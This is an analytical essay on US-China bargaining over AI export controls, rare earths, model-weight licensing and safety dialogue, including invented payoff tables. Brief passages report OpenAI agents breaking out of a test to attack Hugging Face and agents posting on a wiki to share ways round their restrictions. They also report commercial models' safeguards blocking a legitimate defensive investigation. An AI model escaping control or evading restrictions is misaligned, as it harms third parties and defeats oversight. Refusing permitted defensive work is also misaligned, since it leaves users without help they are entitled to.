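The figures below are invented to show how this works. They put both governments' gains and losses on a common scale. The starting assumption is that both sides trust the deal.

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 3, from relief | 4, from the concession |
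| Gives up | 2, the cost of the concession | 1, the value of the control |
| Net gain | 1 | 3 |

Both governments gain, so a deal is possible. If Beijing valued the control at 5, it would lose 1 by accepting and would refuse. Washington could not fix this with an extra payment, because paying 1 would use up its whole gain and only bring Beijing back to zero. If Beijing valued the control at 4.5, a payment of 0.75 from Washington would leave each side better off by 0.25.

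A deal can also fail if the other conditions aren't met. If American companies found a substitute that halved the value of relief to 1.5, Washington would no longer give up 2 for it. If they had no substitute but Washington saw only a 60% chance that access would last, relief would be worth 1.8 and Washington would again refuse. It would accept only if it thought the chance was more than two in three. Beijing has more to gain in the original example, so it would accept even if it thought the American concession had only a 30% chance of lasting.

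Much of the disagreement over China's controls is about how much keeping them is worth to China. People who think officials created a control to trade it away assume that keeping it is worth little (a value near 1), while people who see it as industrial policy or a way to deny technology to rivals assume that keeping it is worth much more (closer to 5). A control meant to keep a rival behind is especially hard to trade, because relaxing it gives the rival the technology the control was meant to withhold.

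### Rare earths, TikTok's algorithm and model weights

| Item | Does Washington want access? | Substitutes | Would access last? | Value to Beijing of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | Yes | Few in the short term | Uncertain | Low for civilian buyers, higher for military ones |
| TikTok's algorithm | Yes, to keep the app running | A new system with a different feed | Yes, for the version licensed | Moderate |
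| Closed model weights | Little sign of it | Stronger American models | Only until the next model | High |
| Published weights | Many companies do; officials are wary | Other open models | Yes, because nobody can withdraw them | None for models already released |

Rare earths come closest to meeting all four conditions. China refines about 91% of the world's magnet rare earths and makes 94% of its permanent magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures quoted by RSIS. Rare earths also matter to AI hardware because chip-making machines use magnets containing dysprosium, and yttrium compounds protect the inside of plasma-etching chambers, according to Geopolitechs. Beijing gives up little by selling to civilian buyers, so it can easily relax the controls.

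Trust is the weakest of the conditions for rare earths. Under the truce, China suspended its October 2025 rules but did not abolish them. CTILS's *Chambers Global Practice Guides* (2026), a guide to Chinese trade law, advised companies to keep following the rules on foreign-made goods during the suspension. China also restricted exports to Japan in January 2026, and in the first two months after that its shipments of rare earths there fell by 78%, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

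Using this leverage also weakens it, because buyers start to look for substitutes. According to CSIS, when Washington cut off China's access to chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved money to local software companies, and its urgency did not fade when the restriction ended a few weeks later. Carmakers that ran short of magnets that spring have the same reason to pay for mines and factories outside China. These take years to build, so China's leverage will probably last for some time.

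So far China has used rare earths to win relief from trade and technology restrictions. It would trade them for a safety commitment only if it wanted one more than lower tariffs or access to chips, and nothing in its public statements suggests that it does. Washington could likewise offer chips for a Chinese safety commitment, but it could not then trade those chips for rare-earth magnets.

TikTok's algorithm met most of the conditions for a short time. Trump wanted the app to stay, the buyers would otherwise have had to build a replacement, and Beijing could allow a licence that left ownership with ByteDance. China consented alongside an American promise on investment barriers. But once the joint venture had a working copy of the algorithm, Beijing lost most of its leverage over that version. It can still hold up improvements if ByteDance's engineers supply them, but an operator with its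 own code and American viewing data can carry on without them.

Closed weights give Beijing little leverage over Washington, because American companies already have stronger models. They can also use most Chinese closed models through an API, which the draft leaves unrestricted. RSIS concludes that China's leverage lies in critical resources, although China is trying to build strength in frontier technology. China may have more influence over governments that have no leading AI company of their own. A ministry in a country that belongs to the World AI Cooperation Organization might accept Chinese terms to run a model on its own servers, but this would not bring Washington to an agreement.

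Once a model's weights are published, Beijing can bargain only over the next release. Schaefer argues that a permanent ban on exporting open models would give up the most momentum Chinese technology has ever gained abroad. Foreign companies want cheap models they can control, and she sees few competitive American options. Because China would lose so much, Washington would have reason to doubt any threat from Beijing to stop publishing models.

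The value of an American concession is also uncertain. Cui dates a change in Beijing's attitude to July or August 2025, when officials began to stress the security of American chips and the protection of China's own chipmakers. Washington later approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese companies, but according to Brookings, none had been sold by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected. This suggests one of the easiest concessions for Washington to offer was worth less to Beijing than it looked. But Beijing's protest at the November rule on rented chips suggests it still values computing power that Chinese companies can use without depending on imported hardware.

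Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates that if Washington let Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers, the United States would have seven times as much AI computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms could use. By 2030 the gap would fall to five times, or to three if China succeeded in making many more of its own chips. With strict enforcement against rentals, smuggling and H200 sales, the gap would be twelve times in 2027. By 2030 it would be seventeen times if Chinese chip production disappointed, but only five if it went well. American policy therefore makes far less difference to the 2030 gap if China's chipmakers do well, changing it only from three times to five. China can substitute its own chips for American ones, so its progress in making them reduces what Washington can ask for in exchange for access to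 American chips.

### What a register could contribute

Beijing could use its control over model releases as leverage by offering to relax it, but under a safety agreement Washington might want Beijing to keep that control and apply it more strictly. If Beijing traded the control away for chips, it would lose a means of enforcing any promise about dangerous releases.

The new registration form records the details of each deal, from which the commerce ministry can learn something about commercial demand and the movement of technology. Under the announcement, companies do not have to report training compute, safety test results or failures. A company that trains a powerful model and uses it only in China has nothing to register, even if the model is dangerous. Foreign customers' use of a model through an API is not registered either. Registering models by capability, as the scientists at the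 International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed, would require a different register.

The ministry has announced no plan to publish the entries or share them with other governments, and no arrangement for outsiders to audit them. Even if it shared the entries, foreign governments could check only some of them:

| Fact | Published model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | Anyone can count them | Only with the developer's cooperation |
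| Capability | Anyone with enough chips can test it | Partly, through an API |
| Training compute | Depends on the developer's word | Depends on the developer's word |
| Protected data used in training | Very hard to establish | Very hard to establish |

Qwen3.8-Max, for example, would reach the draft's compute threshold at about 175 trillion training tokens. If Alibaba said it had used 60 trillion and the true figure were 180 trillion, inspectors could not reliably detect the difference from the model's weights. They would need the data centre's records, which governments have not agreed to show to foreigners.

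A foreign government with a copy of the register could check whether officials enforced the rule by looking for published models that developers had failed to report. This would work best for open models, which outsiders can already examine. Closed models that a developer runs only on its own computers would remain the hardest to check.

The two governments could more easily verify a modest agreement on timing. They might agree to make developers offer a very capable model as a hosted service for a fixed number of days before publishing its weights. Moonshot scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it launched the service, and CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model in that time. Anyone could check such a delay because both dates would be public, and the commerce ministry could enforce it by withholding the licence until the period had passed. Schaefer guessed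 in July that Beijing would adopt a version of this rule by requiring a security assessment before developers released the weights, but the October draft does not require one.

Schaefer mainly objects that the commerce ministry has no expertise in safe AI. Someone else would have to run the tests, and experts do not yet agree on which tests a model should pass. She compares this to the early system for approving data exports, where officials had to judge whether data was safe without a clear definition. She says they stopped approving applications because nobody wanted to be blamed for a mistake. A fixed delay avoids much of this problem because officials only have to check the date. A delay would give defenders time to prepare, but it would not show that a model is safe, and officials would still need an agreed rule for models that failed their tests.

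Washington would also need a way to keep its own promise. It has no standing control on model weights, and when it stopped access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, a customer challenged its authority in court. If China's draft takes effect, Beijing will have a more regular procedure for controlling publication than Washington has, though companies may have less chance to contest Beijing's decisions.

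### Does Washington want Chinese models?

American businesses often use Chinese models. Schaefer says her firm does not care whether a model is Chinese, as long as it is cheap, controllable and good enough. A security incident in July gave Hugging Face another reason to use one. OpenAI was testing agents with reduced safeguards when they broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried American commercial models for its investigation, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

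The administration has been less welcoming. That same month Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that trained their models on the outputs of American models. Schaefer described pressure from both directions, with Beijing limiting what Chinese companies may send abroad and Washington limiting what Americans may use. She said the 2024 American ban on software from the Russian security company Kaspersky worked because no other Russian product took its place, but she doubts that a similar ban would work against China, which has many developers whose products people want.

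If Washington plans to keep Chinese models out, Beijing gains little leverage by threatening to withhold them. Some American officials might welcome a Chinese ban, because it would remove cheap competitors and reduce the spread of models they consider dangerous. Beijing might still have leverage over a few models with strong hacking or biological capabilities, because Washington might offer concessions to get their release restricted. Washington would have less reason to do this for ordinary models, since the restrictions would hurt American businesses and Beijing might impose them anyway.

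A programme by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR) described a tension in American strategy between spreading American AI widely to gain influence and locking down the most advanced systems. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls. If so, the United States has reason to seek joint rules for frontier models, even though it has little wish to buy access to Chinese ones.

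### Will automatic licences stay automatic?

Schaefer expected any licensing system run by the commerce ministry to be slow. Rare-earth licences were delayed even when the seller, the buyer and both countries' leaders wanted the exports to proceed. Delay would matter more for models, because the market can change within months. She also thought a serious accident could lead Beijing to demand approval for every release.

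The October draft addressed part of her objection by promising automatic licences for open release. DeepSeek and MiniMax then registered within six days, which is encouraging, but two early cases are a small sample. The data-export rules are a more useful precedent. China applied them so cautiously that European officials complained to Xi, then relaxed them in 2024. Chinese regulators correct rules that hurt business, but a correction may take longer than a model stays useful.

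American licensing is slow as well. In a CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in March 2026, 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days for export licences, and more than half said they had lost business because of the delays.

Automatic approval also limits what the controls can do for safety, because the licences would record releases without stopping any. Wide discretion lets officials stop a dangerous model, but also lets them delay a harmless one during a trade dispute. A published list of reasons for refusal, such as a test showing that a model can build working cyberattacks, would let officials block dangerous models while making political use easier to spot. The ministry has published no such list. Until it does, foreign customers have reason to doubt that the next model will arrive on time, which weakens the trust that any bargain over releases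 would need.

### Keeping hacking tools from criminals

Both governments say they want to keep dangerous AI away from non-state actors. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said they would set up a protocol on good practice to do this, according to Brookings (2026). The newsletter AI Safety in China noted that the Chinese announcement of the dialogue gave no details of its scope. In October, China's commerce ministry cited the same danger as a reason for its proposed controls on malicious-code tools. The proposal is stronger evidence of a shared interest than diplomatic language, because China's own companies would have to obey the rule.

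A shared interest in the result does not guarantee restraint, because publishing a strong model also brings business and prestige. Suppose publication is worth 2 to a country, and criminals' use of the model harms each country by 3, whoever published it. A second, equally capable model adds no harm. If neither country publishes, both get 0. If only one does, the publisher gets −1 and the other country gets −3. If both publish, each gets −1.

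In this case a country does best to hold back if it expects the other to, and to publish if it expects the other to publish. Neither needs to be paid to hold back, but each needs good reason to trust that the other will, which advance notice or joint testing could help provide. If publication is worth 4 to each country, each does better to publish regardless of what the other does, and talks about a shared danger will not change that by themselves. China's promise of automatic licences for its best open models suggests that it values publication highly, at least for models not dangerous enough to worry its officials.

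Even a successful agreement on criminals would leave out other dangers. Imran Khalid, in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), notes that the Hugging Face attack and an earlier incident involved OpenAI's own agents. In the earlier one, the agents wrote about 18,000 posts on an abandoned German wiki to share ways of getting around their restrictions. Neither case involved criminals or a Chinese model, and export controls would not have stopped either. Both are better reasons for having the incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September.

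Each government also has reason to keep strong hacking tools for its own use. China's draft restricts tools that search for software flaws, and the United States limited foreign access to Anthropic's models in June. These measures can keep such tools from both criminals and the other government. A safety agreement would have to address both effects, perhaps by letting the two countries exchange information about a dangerous capability without sharing the tool itself. China's rules on undisclosed software flaws already make some of that exchange illegal.

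### Should safety talks stay separate from trade?

Trade talks bring together officials who can make concessions. The separate AI meeting in Geneva in 2024 had no second round, but in 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng could deal with AI, tariffs and licences in the same week. Bessent also has more influence over chip controls than his formal role suggests. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but according to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it.

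Kate Koren, Scott Kennedy and their colleagues at CSIS make the strongest case against such bargaining. They write that before 2022 governments did not bargain with export controls, and changed them only when the threat, the technology or an adversary's behaviour changed. After Washington traded controls for economic concessions in 2025, allies and adversaries had reason to doubt that the controls had really been about security. Allies became less willing to adopt matching controls, since Washington might drop its own in the next deal. CSIS also finds that the truce has effectively paused all American export-control action that could be seen as affecting China. The November rule shows that this pause had limits, but the argument about credibility still applies.

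The same thing could happen to safety measures. If Beijing restricted a model because it could help someone make a weapon, then relaxed the rule in return for chips, Washington would have little reason to believe Beijing's next warning. A safety promise made as part of the trade package could also expire with it. The main suspensions end on 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip rule and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of the détente.

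Supporters of a link can reply that the wider relationship affects separate talks too, since China raised its complaints about chips in Geneva anyway. They can also argue that countries keep promises more reliably when breaking them has consequences. That argument is sound for large commitments, such as a limit on training, which neither government would make without getting something in return. It is weaker for a telephone line or a shared testing method, which each side would want even during a trade dispute.

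Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Washington would gain this without making any trade concession, but the same argument gives Beijing a reason to disclose little. Semafor found that American supporters of a dialogue were also wary of trusting China, while sceptics feared it could backfire. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for the two countries to develop a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular contact would be hard to maintain if every new export control led one side to cancel a meeting.

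Some proposals would make the controls less disruptive. CSIS suggests that the two governments negotiate standards for adding items to control lists, listing and removing companies, checking end users, and applying rules abroad. Cui proposes three mechanisms from trade negotiations. Under a standstill, neither side would introduce new restrictions during talks. The two sides would then remove existing restrictions step by step, and a ratchet would prevent them from bringing those back. China's registration requirement and the American rule on rented chips, both introduced in the autumn of 2026, would have tested a standstill within weeks. Both governments would probably insist on an exception for dangerous technology, which would give each a reason to describe its next trade measure as a safety measure.

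Some people concerned about AI safety think controls on China must come before any restraint at home. Rhodium Group associates this argument with Anthropic and with advocates of tight controls. It holds that if AI systems can soon build their own successors without human help, the leading country may gain a decisive advantage. The United States could then safely slow its own development only if China slowed too, and tighter chip controls are a way to slow China without its consent. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, and others in the industry reply that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance and end its dependence on American chips.

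The two governments could agree to slow AI development together, without either holding the other back by force. That would require inspections of data centres, which neither has accepted. Without them, the people who most fear a race have a reason to support US chip controls, which Beijing cites as proof that Washington is racing.
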